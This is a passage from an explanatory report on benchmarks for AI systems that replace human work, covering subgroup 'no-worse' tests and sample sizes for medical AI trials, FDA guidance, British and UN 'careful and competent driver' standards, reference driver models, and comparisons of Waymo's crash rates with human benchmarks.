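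| Number of groups | Chance of passing all tests with 757 cases per arm in each group | Cases per arm in each group for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 757 |
| 5 | 59% | 1,150 |
| 10 | 35% | 1,312 |
| 20 | 12% | 1,470 |

As the number of groups grows, the number of cases needed in each group rises slowly, but the total rises quickly because every group needs its own cases. Ten groups need 13,120 cases per arm, 17 times as many as a single overall verdict needs. If the cases are cancers and appear at the rate seen in MASAI, each arm needs nearly two million women, even if the groups are all the same size. Far fewer cases are needed if the AI is actually better. If it finds 92% in every group and the doctors find 90%, about 608 cases per arm in each group are enough.

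Few studies come close to these numbers. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) compared two types of clinical model across 156 groups of patients, and only 57 were large enough to reveal the differences it tested for. The usual confidence intervals were also too narrow for groups of fewer than about 100 people, so results for the smallest groups could look more certain than they were.

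The no-worse rule requires a separate verdict on each group, so a test for differences between groups cannot replace it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises researchers to test for an interaction, meaning a difference in the AI's effect between groups, instead of testing each group separately. It estimates that this takes about four times the sample needed for the main effect. But an AI that helps city patients a lot and villagers a little has a large interaction even though it leaves neither group worse off, and an AI that is six points worse for both groups has no interaction.

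### Making the test affordable

One remedy is to allow wider margins for small groups. If a group has 200 diseased scans per arm, the margin must be about 9.7 points for the AI to have a 90% chance of passing. But the smallest groups, often the ones the rule is meant to protect, could then lose almost twice as much as everyone else.

The regulator could instead keep the five-point margin and accept weaker proof. This is more honest because it has to state how much extra risk the group bears. If the regulator raises the accepted chance of approving an AI that is five points worse from 2.5% to 20%, then with 200 scans per arm, an AI as good as the doctors passes about 80% of the time, up from 38%.

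Pooling borrows information from other groups. A hierarchical model assumes that the AI's true lead varies from group to group around a common average, and it pulls each group's result towards that average:

pooled lead = w × (the group's own lead) + (1 − w) × (the average lead), where w = τ² ÷ (τ² + s²)

Here τ is the typical spread of true leads between groups, and s is the standard error of the group's own result. Suppose the AI leads by one point on average and τ is three points. In one group with 72 diseased scans per arm, the AI is eight points behind, with a standard error of five. Then w is 0.26, and the pooled estimate is that the AI is 1.4 points behind. The group's own interval runs from 18 points worse to two better, while the narrower pooled interval runs from about six worse to four better.

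Pooling a group's results with everyone else's is sensible if the group's bad result was mostly luck, but dangerous if the group differs for a physical reason. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin, are an example. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, cite a 2020 study of two hospitals in which dangerously low oxygen went undetected three times as often in Black patients as in White ones. Pooling all patients' results would have made the fault look smaller. A hospital should therefore pool only groups that it has no particular reason to think are different.

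Designers can also test fewer groups. With 757 cases per arm in each group, four groups would all pass about 66% of the time, compared with 35% for ten. Designers should name the groups before they see results, since a company that chose afterwards could leave out the ones that failed. Under the guidelines for AI trials, researchers should also separate these planned analyses from exploratory ones and report when a planned one is too small.

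Monitoring after release can collect cases that a trial couldn't, but someone must decide how large a change should set off an alarm. Roy and colleagues tested one common method, which adds up small deviations until they cross a threshold, on simulated patients with 16 diseases. Whether it missed real changes or raised false alarms depended much more on which random set of patients they had generated than on the disease, so a threshold tuned at one hospital might not work at another. Monitoring of real patients could do better or worse. Once the AI has taken over, the hospital also has to keep some doctors reading a sample of each group's scans, or it can compare the AI only with its own past performance.

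### What medical studies and regulators do

Most medical AI reaches the market without anything like this test. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, reviewed every AI device the FDA had cleared by 5 December 2025. Only 34 were linked to registered prospective trials, and three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Most of the studies were observational. They tended to enroll small groups of similar patients, often excluded vulnerable people and rarely analysed results by subgroup. Xtalks' *What the FDA's Draft Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Devices Means* cites an earlier review in which 3.6% of AI device approvals reported patients' race or ethnicity and fewer than 10% reported anything about income or social position. Even MASAI did not record ethnicity, so its result can't be compared across ethnic groups.

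According to Mondaq's *AI may make your device more efficient*, the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices recommends that companies plan their subgroup analyses in advance, generally by sex, gender, age, race, ethnicity, disease characteristics, clinical site and equipment. Equipment belongs on the list, since Google's mammography software recalled far more women on one scanner than on another. The FDA also wants data representative of all relevant demographic groups throughout a device's life, according to Orrick's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025).

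In the draft text reproduced by Innolitics, the FDA asks for evidence on whether a device benefits all relevant groups "similarly". This is close to the no-worse rule, but it compares groups with one another rather than each group with the service it had before. System C in the hospital example would pass the no-worse rule, but whether one extra point for villagers and two for city patients counts as similar is a matter of judgment.

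The draft is still not final. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the FDA moved it from the second tier of its priorities to the top tier for fiscal 2027. Guidance on pulse oximeters is in the second tier. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which is final, covers changes to AI software that a company plans before release. Under the no-worse rule, each such change would need a fresh check, because an update that improves average performance can harm a group. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) also asked for comments on how to evaluate and monitor devices that use generative AI.

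### How many groups, and who gets a veto

Critics of the rule point out that the list of groups has no natural end. Two sexes, six age bands, five ethnic groups, four scanners and ten hospitals make 2,400 combinations. MASAI's AI arm had about 420 cancers, fewer than one for every five combinations. If every patient counted as a group, no replacement could pass. The clinic's doctors found 13 diseased patients whom its AI missed, so those 13 would have been worse off with the AI however many others it helped.

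The rule therefore has to address the risks to identifiable groups, and someone has to choose the groups. A reasonable list would include groups for which there is a known reason to expect a difference, such as people with different skin tones when the system uses an optical sensor, and groups that have had poor service before. A computer search of the data can suggest others, but groups found this way will often appear worse off by chance, and testing on new cases is the only way to tell whether the harm is real.

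Another objection is that a single small group can block a large benefit. Suppose an AI is far better than the doctors in nine groups and only as good in the tenth, which has just 72 diseased scans per arm. With a five-point margin, the AI has about a 17% chance of passing the test in the tenth group, so it will probably fail overall. A regulator could instead refuse the AI only if a significance test shows harm to a group. But with 72 scans per arm, that test would miss a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% about 60% of the time, so the small group would bear most of the risk of error.

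In many cases the hospital can avoid this choice by replacing doctors only where the AI passes. If System A reads the city patients' scans and doctors keep reading the villagers' scans, they find 896 of the 1,000 diseased patients, compared with 876 for System A alone and 858 for System C. Suriyakumar and colleagues used the same approach, with the simpler model in place of the doctors. It works well when the groups are scanners, hospitals or cities. If a regulator treated cities as groups, Waymo's poor result in Austin would count against it only there. The approach works badly when staff would have to sort patients by ethnicity, and it can't work when one car shares the road with cyclists, pedestrians and other drivers at once. In that case, a strict rule may prevent deaths in one group while allowing more deaths in another.

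*Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions* (2026) argues that requiring a policy to harm nobody is often unrealistic. It proposes ranking groups by their expected gain divided by the worst harm they might expect, and starting with those at the top. This suits a gradual introduction, when the AI can't serve everyone yet, but the ranking doesn't settle whether the groups at the bottom should ever be switched to the AI.

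### When the old service was poor

The same work points out that harm is relative to a chosen reference. This is the rule's weakest point because, as with parity, an AI that only matches a poor service passes. Past data can also conceal how poor a group's service was. Roy and colleagues describe a 2019 study of software that estimated patients' care needs from what their care had cost. Less had been spent on Black patients, so the software gave them lower scores than equally ill White patients, and checking the scores against spending would not have revealed the problem.

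Requiring the AI to do as well for villagers as the doctors do for city patients could hurt the villagers. System C finds 81% of diseased villagers, so it would fail against the doctors' 85% in the city, and the villagers would keep their current service, which finds 80%. A regulator could instead let the hospital switch once the AI at least matches the villagers' current service, and set the city's service as a target that the hospital must reach by a fixed date.

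## The view that the standard should be fixed, not the human average

Parity, a required lead and the no-worse rule all depend on how well people do now, so a poor human record makes them easier for an AI to meet. Supporters of a fixed standard would base it on what the task requires and hold any decision-maker to it, however well or badly people now do the job.

In driving, the main problem with the average is that it mixes good drivers with very bad ones. Suppose drunk, exhausted and distracted people drive 5% of all miles and crash ten times as often per mile as everyone else. If everyone else has one crash per million miles, the average is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10, or 1.45 crashes per million miles. An automated car that matched the average would crash 45% more often than a sober, rested, attentive person.

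The human average also changes over time. Britain aims to cut deaths and serious injuries on its roads by 65% by 2035, compared with 2022–24. If it succeeds and people drive as much as they do now, a car that only matched today's average would cause nearly three times as many of these casualties per mile as the average vehicle in 2035. The average could also get worse without anyone driving differently. If automated cars took over the journeys of the most careful drivers first, the remaining human drivers would have a worse record, and the next automated car would have a lower standard to meet.

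A driving examiner marks a learner against a list of skills and faults, and the result doesn't depend on how other people drive. Similarly, a motorist in Britain commits the offence of careless driving by falling below the standard of a competent and careful driver, even if many other people drive just as badly. Software held to that standard would have to meet the same requirement that the law already sets for human drivers.

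### How Britain chose its standard

The Law Commissions, in their joint report of January 2022, described three possible standards for automated vehicles:

- As safe as a competent and careful human driver.
- As safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault. This is about blame, so a car could meet it and still fail to avoid other people's mistakes.
- Safer overall than the average human driver. This allows a car to make some mistakes that no careful person would make, as long as it prevents more harm than it causes.

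All respondents to the Commissions' consultation agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about the details. The Commissions therefore recommended a law requiring the Secretary of State for Transport to publish a standard. The then government proposed the competent and careful driver as the standard, which 56% of those who responded supported and 39% opposed. Several opponents wanted a higher standard, while others doubted that automated vehicles could meet this one or that it would reduce collisions.

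The Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024. Its wording, "equivalent to, or higher than" careful and competent drivers, makes those drivers the minimum standard and lets ministers require more. The government held a call for evidence in 2025, which drew 80 responses, and commissioned workshops with the public.

The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes six workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk, with drivers and non-drivers meeting separately. The share who thought "careful and competent" was a reasonable benchmark for automated vehicles rose from 37.9% before the workshops to 72.6% afterwards. Participants began with very different ideas of what the phrase meant. One thought that half of drivers already qualified, while others wanted the standard to match the best 5%. Some of the rise in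 support came after the researchers showed them a scale of driving quality that placed the careful and competent driver well above the average one. The workshops are therefore good evidence that people want something better than the average driver, but weak evidence that they would understand the phrase that way without an explanation.

In June 2026 the government proposed not to go above the minimum. *Automated vehicles* gives three reasons. Nobody had defined a higher standard that regulators could measure. A stricter British rule would add to the requirements companies face internationally, which would delay cars that might save lives. And the government expects careful and competent cars to make the roads safer, because the minimum is already above the average driver's level.

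The claim that nobody can measure a higher standard is the weakest of these. The Dutch vehicle authority, which is working out how to assess automated lane-keeping systems, defines the careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. That is already a much higher standard than an ordinary licence requires. One workshop participant suggested using the advanced driving test, and others liked the idea. The delay argument is stronger, but it depends on how much time a stricter rule would add, and the consultation gives no estimate. A survey by the consultancy DG Cities also provides some evidence in favour of a higher standard, which it found could significantly increase public support for the cars.

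The government also decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Britain has no large fleets of driverless cars, and small pilots could not show within a few years whether a car had met such a target. Collision records for some police areas are unreliable, and crash statistics become available only after the Secretary of State has to decide whether to authorise a vehicle.

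One of the ten draft principles covers the transfer of risk between groups. The consultation says better road safety should not come at any group's expense, but the principle rules out only a "disproportionate" increase in a group's risk. A company could argue that a small rise in danger for cyclists was proportionate to a large gain in safety for everyone else.

The UK's statement of safety principles for automated vehicles is still a draft. The government's *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) says that ministers plan to put it before Parliament in 2027.

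### UN Regulation No. 185 and China's rule

The United Nations forum that writes vehicle standards approved a global regulation on automated driving in June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports support from Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The regulation requires, "as a general concept", that an automated system be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver".

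The rule, which will become Regulation No. 185, can take effect no earlier than the end of January 2027, though UN News expected it to do so in about a month. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July 2026 gives countries six months to object, and the rule takes effect unless more than a fifth of them object.

The forum also approved a non-binding version of the rule for countries such as the United States, China and Canada that belong to a different treaty. Both versions cover cars that can do all the driving in certain conditions, including cars that ask a person to take over when the conditions change.

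*UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (Inside Global Tech, 2026), an article by the law firm Covington, explains that a manufacturer must write a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence, rather than pass a fixed set of tests. One claim might be that the car will not hit a child who runs out from between parked cars if a careful driver could have stopped. The argument would be that the car slows down near parked cars and brakes quickly, and the evidence would come from simulations, test tracks and public roads. The authority that approves vehicles then reviews the case and checks whether the manufacturer has considered every situation it could reasonably have foreseen.

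The company must also have an audited safety management system, fit the car with a safety data recorder, and report serious events once the car is in use. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) reports that Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, said the rule relies more on these measures than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

The regulation does not define the competent and careful driver, so experts are writing guidance on the term. Under one proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, each manufacturer would explain how it interprets and applies the idea. The manufacturer could compare the car with a model of a human driver, assess the car's behaviour, or do both, and authorities would not presume either approach to be better. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026)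 reports that the forum could adopt the guidance in March 2027.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), China's representative told a UN meeting in January 2026 that the country's national rule was based on the draft of the non-binding version, with additional and more detailed provisions. A detailed national rule leaves companies less room for interpretation, but other countries may not accept an approval based on it.

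### Testing for a careful driver

The method closest to a driving test is to watch how the car drives. Britain's driving examiners and vehicle approval agency have adapted the examiners' marking framework for automated vehicles. They plan to use it first for commercial pilot schemes and expect it to support full authorisation later. The draft British principles cover the same skills that most respondents and workshop participants named, such as controlling the vehicle, anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. An assessor can explain a failure in plain terms, for example that the car pulled out too late at a roundabout.

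A second method is to simulate a dangerous moment and calculate whether a careful person could have avoided the crash. This requires a reference driver, a mathematical model of how such a person reacts. Regulation No. 157, an earlier UN rule on automated lane-keeping, defines one for cases such as another car cutting in on a motorway. The model driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking then takes 0.6 seconds to reach full force, about three-quarters of the force of gravity.

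Suppose a slower car cuts in ahead, and the car behind is closing on it at 10 metres per second, or 36 km/h. The gap shrinks as follows:

- Before the model driver brakes: 1.15 × 10 = 11.5 metres.
- While the braking builds up: 5.5 metres.
- At full braking, until the speeds match: 3.9 metres.

The careful model driver therefore needs a gap of about 21 metres to avoid a crash. The automated car must also avoid a crash if the other car cuts in 25 metres ahead, but a collision after a cut-in at 15 metres would not count against it, because the model driver would crash too.

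The calculation also addresses the British government's point about measuring a higher standard. A regulator could set one by making the model driver react 0.3 seconds faster, which would reduce the necessary gap to 18 metres. Software that started braking after 0.3 seconds would need only about 12.5 metres, so the present model allows some crashes that a good automated car could prevent.

Waymo uses its own reference driver, NIEON, short for "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict". *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that the company tests its software in situations where someone else creates the danger, and compares it with NIEON on the number of collisions and the number likely to cause injury. Waymo estimated NIEON's response times from human drivers who were watching the road, and the model takes longer to respond when a danger develops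 gradually. Waymo can make the test stricter by shortening the response time, and it uses a faster model for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for those with other vehicles. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes NIEON as a pioneering model because it could steer as well as brake to avoid a collision.

*Benchmarking Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that these models are still simple. They are rule-based and can handle only one to three other road users at a time, far fewer than at a busy junction. The paper proposes training a large model on recordings of real human driving instead. But a model that learns from ordinary drivers will also learn their bad habits, and may end up close to the average that a fixed standard is meant to replace. The British draft would guard against this by requiring any human data used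 for comparison to represent unimpaired, undistracted drivers who obey the rules.

The last method, which Koopman and Widen set out in *A Reasonable Driver Standard for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2023), applies after a crash. They oppose judging automated cars by total harm alone. For each crash that an automated vehicle causes, they would ask what an attentive, unimpaired human driver would have done in its place. The manufacturer would be liable for the car's driving if it did worse than that person would have, as a negligent human driver would be, but not if it did as well. A good average safety record would be no defence, just as a motorist who runs a red light cannot escape blame by pointing to 30 years without an accident.

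This gives a company a reason to fix mistakes that barely affect its statistics. A regulator cannot use it to decide whether to approve a car that has not yet been on the road. It may also be stricter in practice than it sounds. When the British researchers showed workshop participants a crash scenario, the participants rarely accepted any excuse and thought that a careful and competent driver would have avoided the crash. A jury that reasons this way would hold automated cars to a nearly perfect standard. Calculating what a reference driver could have done with the recorded speeds and distances would help correct for hindsight.

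### Fixed goals in medicine

Medical regulators sometimes set a performance goal, a fixed minimum score that a device must reach in a trial with no human comparator. The best-known example for AI is the 2018 trial of IDx-DR, software that looks for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina that can cause blindness. Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten American primary care offices. Staff photographed each person's eyes, and the software either referred the person to an eye specialist or advised another test in a year. No doctor checked its answer. The researchers judged the software's accuracy against an independent centre's grades of more detailed images of the same eyes.

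| | Goal | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

The software clearly met the specificity goal. Its sensitivity was above the goal, but the lower end of the confidence interval was about three points below it. A regulator who required the whole interval to be above 85% would have rejected the software. About 200 participants had the disease, and an AI scoring 87.2% would have to be tested on nearly 900 such people for its whole interval to be above 85%. So even with a fixed standard, someone has to choose how strong the evidence must be.

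A fixed goal makes trials much smaller, because there is no second group whose results also vary by chance. If T is the goal and A is the AI's true success rate, the number of cases needed is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × A(1 − A) ÷ (A − T)²

If an AI's true sensitivity is 90%, a trial needs about 378 diseased cases for a 90% chance of showing that it exceeds a fixed standard of 85%. A non-inferiority trial against doctors who also find 90% of cases, with a five-point margin, needs 757 diseased cases in each of two groups, or four times as many in total. A fixed standard also prevents the gradual decline that can occur when each new system only has to come close to the last one approved.

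The FDA authorised IDx-DR in April 2018 and created a category for software that diagnoses eye disease from images of the retina. The rule for that category requires companies to report sensitivity, specificity and the chance that a positive or negative answer is right. They must test the software under the conditions in which people will use it, and show how much results vary with the operator and the camera. But the rule contains no minimum score, so the goals depend on each company's trial and the FDA's review of it. Later products can usually enter the category by showing that they are substantially equivalent to one already on the market, so the gradual decline could return.

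This arrangement suits software that answers one yes-or-no question. Setting a goal would be much harder for the generative AI devices on which the FDA has asked for comments, because they may describe anything in an image.

### Vague words and uncertain outcomes

The most common complaint about the careful and competent driver standard is that nobody knows exactly what it means. One workshop participant counted 15 different opinions in the room. Some respondents to the British call for evidence, summarised in *Automated vehicles*, objected that the related test of avoiding "unreasonable risk", which the UN rule also uses, is too vague to apply. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) notes that a company could compare its car with a careful and competent driver on crashes, broken traffic rules or the effect on traffic flow. A car might do well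 on one of these measures and badly on another.

Courts cope with the same vagueness in careless driving cases, but they judge one event whose facts they can examine. A regulator has to decide in advance about every situation a car might meet, and the vagueness benefits the company, which can choose the interpretation its car satisfies. The proposed UN guidance would make companies explain their interpretation but still let them choose it. A regulator could do more by publishing its own list of scenarios and its own reference driver before any company applies. That would also suit the workshop participants. When the researchers asked what evidence they would trust most, 35 of 84 chose independent certification or audits, and only 11 chose a comparison with a careful and competent driver.

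A more serious objection is that good behaviour in a test may not produce good outcomes on the road. The British government holds that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the fleet will be as safe as such drivers and the roads will be safer overall. A short driving test works for people because the examiner can assume a lot about them, such as that someone who stops for a pedestrian in a red coat will also stop for one in a green coat. Software may not generalise this way.

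Testing many more situations helps, but even a car that passes 1,000 scenarios picked at random from the hazards on real roads could be worse than human drivers. By the same rule used for clean miles, its true failure rate could be as high as 3 in 1,000. If it meets such a hazard every 100 miles, that would allow up to 30 failures per million miles. Human drivers had about four crashes per million miles in the insurers' study of Waymo, so at that rate the car would crash more often than they did even if only one failure in five led to a crash. Companies can run millions of simulated scenarios to reduce this uncertainty, but then the result depends on how realistic the simulation is.

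A car's good behaviour can also change how other people drive. Rural drivers in the workshops worried that cars following every rule exactly would frustrate people into taking risks, and one respondent to the call for evidence thought an overcautious car might provoke more aggressive driving. Such a car would get full marks on a behavioural test even if crashes around it increased.

The British law partly deals with this through its second aim, safer roads overall, because the Secretary of State has to assess and report on the fleet's performance every year. The aim resembles the positive risk balance that Germany's ethics commission proposed, but the annual review happens after the cars are on the road, so it can limit but not prevent the harm from a bad approval.

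### When local doctors do better than the goal

A single national goal can be too low for one hospital and too high for another. Suppose a regulator requires software that reads scans to find 75% of diseased cases. The clinic's AI finds 80%, so it would pass, even though the daytime doctors find 85%. If the clinic replaced those doctors because the AI was approved, it would miss five more of every 100 diseased patients. If the regulator raised the goal to 85%, the AI would fail, and night patients would still have doctors who find 74%.

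The eye test shows why a goal can still be reasonable. Many people with diabetes never see an eye specialist, so their alternative to the software may be no examination. The same score would be a poor reason to replace specialists for patients who already see one every year.

It makes sense for the regulator to use the fixed standard to decide whether a company may sell the software, and for each hospital to compare the software with its own doctors before replacing them. Even if the AI and the doctors read the same scans and rarely disagree, a comparison with a five-point margin needs about 421 diseased cases, which would take the clinic more than four years to collect. Hospitals with similar patients and scanners could pool their cases, but the pooled result could hide a hospital whose doctors are much better than the rest.

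## Which people the AI is compared with

A hospital that compares software with its own doctors still has to decide which doctors to use. It could use their average, the best of them, or the one who would otherwise have read a particular patient's scan. The four positions first differ on this choice. Parity and a required lead usually start from the average of the people who do the job now, the no-worse rule from whoever served each group before, and a fixed standard from a model of a person, such as the careful and competent driver. Driving provides the best evidence of how much the choice matters, because researchers have measured the same cars in several ways.

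### How Waymo builds its human benchmark

Waymo compares its cars with all human drivers in the areas it serves, including drunk, tired and distracted ones. The company's reason is that this shows how its cars change the current situation. For injury crashes, its researchers build the human figure in four steps:

1. They count the passenger vehicles in injury crashes that police recorded in the counties where Waymo operates, and divide by the miles people drove there.
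2. They leave freeways out of both the crashes and the miles, because the comparison covers only ordinary streets.
3. They raise the result to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police.
4. They reweight it towards the places where Waymo drives most.

Some benchmarks for human drivers count crashed vehicles instead of crashes because the average police-reported crash involves about 1.8 vehicles. Dividing the number of crashes by the miles driven by all vehicles would make human drivers look nearly twice as safe as they are.

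Suppose a city's police record 544 vehicles in injury crashes, 340 of them downtown and 204 in the suburbs. People drive 100 million miles downtown and 300 million in the suburbs, so the raw rate is 1.36 per million miles. If police hear of only 68% of injury crashes, the true numbers are about 500 downtown and 300 in the suburbs, and the rate rises to 2.0. That makes 5 per million miles downtown and 1 in the suburbs. Now suppose robotaxis do 40% of their driving downtown, while everyone else does 25%. The reweighted benchmark is

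0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6

A robotaxi fleet with 0.5 injury crashes per million miles would have 63% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers using the raw human rate, 75% fewer after the correction and 81% fewer after the reweighting.

Both adjustments usually help Waymo, and there is a good reason for each. Companies running driverless cars must report any crash in which someone alleges an injury, while ordinary drivers often don't report their crashes. But the estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported is national, reporting habits vary from place to place, and Waymo gives no confidence interval for it. Without the correction, Waymo's overall advantage in injury crashes would fall from 82% to about 74%.

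The reweighting comes from Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), all Waymo employees, in *Dynamic Benchmarks*. They divided three counties into cells of about 1.3 square kilometres and worked out how often people would crash if their driving were distributed across the cells as Waymo's is. Depending on the severity of the crash, this raised the human rate by 10% to 47% in San Francisco and by 12% to 20% in the county around Phoenix. In Los Angeles the change ranged from a 7% decrease to a 34% increase. They could adjust for time of day only in San Francisco, where the effect ranged from a 2% decrease to a 16% increase. Waymo's published figures don't include the time-of-day adjustment.

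The right benchmark also changes as a fleet expands. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, describe an early driverless fleet in San Francisco that began in areas with fewer crashes than the county average. After it opened to paying passengers across the county, the human benchmark for the streets it used was more than 30% above that average. Using the county average throughout would have made the cars look safer than they were at first, relative to human drivers on the same streets, and less safe later.

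These are Waymo's results up to the end of June 2026.

| | Waymo's miles (millions) | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | Injury crashes per million miles, people | Fewer injury crashes | Fewer serious-injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 90% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 94% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 100% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 100% |
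| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% | 100% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 95% |

Waymo's lead over human drivers varies mostly because the human rate does. Waymo's own rate is similar everywhere, while the human rate in San Francisco is more than three times the rate in Phoenix. If Waymo's San Francisco cars were compared with Phoenix's drivers, their lead would be 66% instead of 90%, though Phoenix's streets are probably easier.

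Serious-injury crashes, which include fatal ones, are rare enough that the percentages should be read with care. Over all 271.3 million miles, the benchmark predicts 58 such crashes and Waymo had three, which is strong evidence that its rate is lower than the benchmark's. In Atlanta, the benchmark predicts about two and Waymo had none, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would also have had none there about 15% of the time.

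In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) applied the same approach to Waymo's first 56.7 million rider-only miles and split the crashes into 11 types. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, the largest reduction of any type, and was not significantly worse than the human benchmark in any type. These figures leave out freeways, for which Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues have since built human benchmarks in *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*.

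### An independent count

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, accounts for unreported crashes without adjusting the human figures. It instead removes the driverless-car crashes that an ordinary driver would not have reported.

The researchers began with the reports that US rules required companies running driverless cars to file between July 2021 and December 2024. After merging duplicates, they dropped about a quarter of the incidents because the car was off the public road, a person was driving, or nothing that counts as a crash had happened. That left 736. They read each description and asked whether "a reasonable person" would have told the police about the incident. They answered yes or maybe for 159, or 22%. Of these, 89 involved Waymo, and 64 of those 89 happened with no human driver in the car. Waymo drove about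 50 million driverless miles in that period.

| | All reportable crashes per million miles, Waymo and people | Difference | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo and people | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 and 4.63 | 76% fewer | 0.25 and 1.33 | 81% fewer |
| San Francisco | 1.56 and 2.40 | 35% fewer | 0.31 and 1.27 | 76% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 and 4.01 | 71% fewer | 0.39 and 1.73 | 77% fewer |
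| Austin | 3.60 and 3.48 | 3% more | 0 and 1.42 | Too few miles |
| All | 1.28 and 4.06 | 68% fewer | 0.28 and 1.49 | 81% fewer |

The overall human rate gives most weight to Los Angeles and Phoenix, where people drive most. Weighting the cities by Waymo's miles instead changes the 68% to 67%.

IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) rounds the Austin result to 4% more crashes than human drivers, but that result is based on two crashes in about 555,000 miles. With so few crashes, the true rate could have been anywhere from about an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there and reports 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

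Both analyses cover injury crashes and found nearly the same reduction, 81% and 82%. The 68% figure covers every crash worth reporting, including those that only damaged vehicles. The closest comparison is an earlier Waymo analysis of 7.1 million miles, which found 55% fewer police-reported crashes.

The two analyses find similar percentage differences but very different injury rates. Waymo's analysis has 0.67 crashes for its cars and 3.77 for people, while Teoh and colleagues have 0.28 and 1.49. Waymo counts every alleged injury and raises the human figure to match. Teoh and colleagues exclude minor cases, such as someone who complained of pain but left the scene, and use the police figures without adjustment. Each method treats the cars and the people alike, so the ratios are similar. Comparing Waymo's rate from one analysis with the human rate from the other would put its lead at 55% (0.67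 against 1.49) or 93% (0.28 against 3.77).

The two benchmarks differ most in San Francisco, where the human injury rate is 6.71 in Waymo's and 1.27 in the institute's. The correction for unreported crashes and the largest reweighting that Chen and colleagues found would together explain a factor of about 2.2 in this 5.3-fold difference. Much of the rest probably comes from geography. The institute used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while its researchers understood Waymo to be driving mainly within San Francisco itself. The institute's 76% reduction is based on five Waymo crashes, so allowing for chance, the true figure could be between about 43% and 92%, a range that includes Waymo's 90%.

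The 35% figure for all crashes in San Francisco is probably too low. Chen and colleagues warn that some California police agencies record only some crashes without injuries, or none. The institute's numbers fit that warning, since 53% of San Francisco's recorded human crashes involved injuries, compared with 43% in Los Angeles and 29% in Phoenix, although Arizona also has a lower damage threshold for reporting. If San Francisco's injury share matched that of Los Angeles, its human crash rate would be about 2.9 and Waymo's lead about 47%.

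The institute's method depends on judgement. Jang (2026), an independent researcher, tested that judgement in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* by having a language model read the crash descriptions and apply a written version of the same question. The model labelled 26.8% of the crashes reportable or possibly reportable, compared with the institute's 21.6%. If Waymo's driverless crashes were undercounted in that proportion, its overall lead would shrink from 68% to about 61%. Jang also found that many descriptions omit facts recorded elsewhere in the same report. In 46% of the crashes where a report named a police agency, the description never mentioned the police and the model had answered no.

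### Sober drivers, newer cars and taxis

The average driver's performance is easy to measure. Teoh and colleagues say that asking how well a human could drive is an equally legitimate question. A crash rate for sober drivers is harder to calculate, because police reports often show whether a driver in a crash was drunk, but nobody records how many miles sober people drive.

The size of Waymo's lead makes up for some of this gap. To match its injury rate, sober and attentive drivers would need 82% fewer injury crashes than the average driver. If impaired and distracted people drive 5% of miles, they would have to cause about 83% of injury crashes for that to be true. In the earlier example, where impaired and distracted drivers crashed ten times as often as everyone else, sober and attentive drivers had only 31% fewer crashes than average. Compared with those drivers, Waymo would still be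 far ahead on injuries, but the 35% lead that the institute found for all crashes in San Francisco would almost disappear.

Drivers of newer cars are another possible comparator, since many new cars brake automatically in an emergency. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, made this comparison using insurance claims over 25 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general. Compared with drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021, it had 86% and 90% fewer. The stricter comparator reduced Waymo's advantage by only two percentage points, although the figures imply that drivers of the newer cars had roughly 15% to 20% fewer claims than average.

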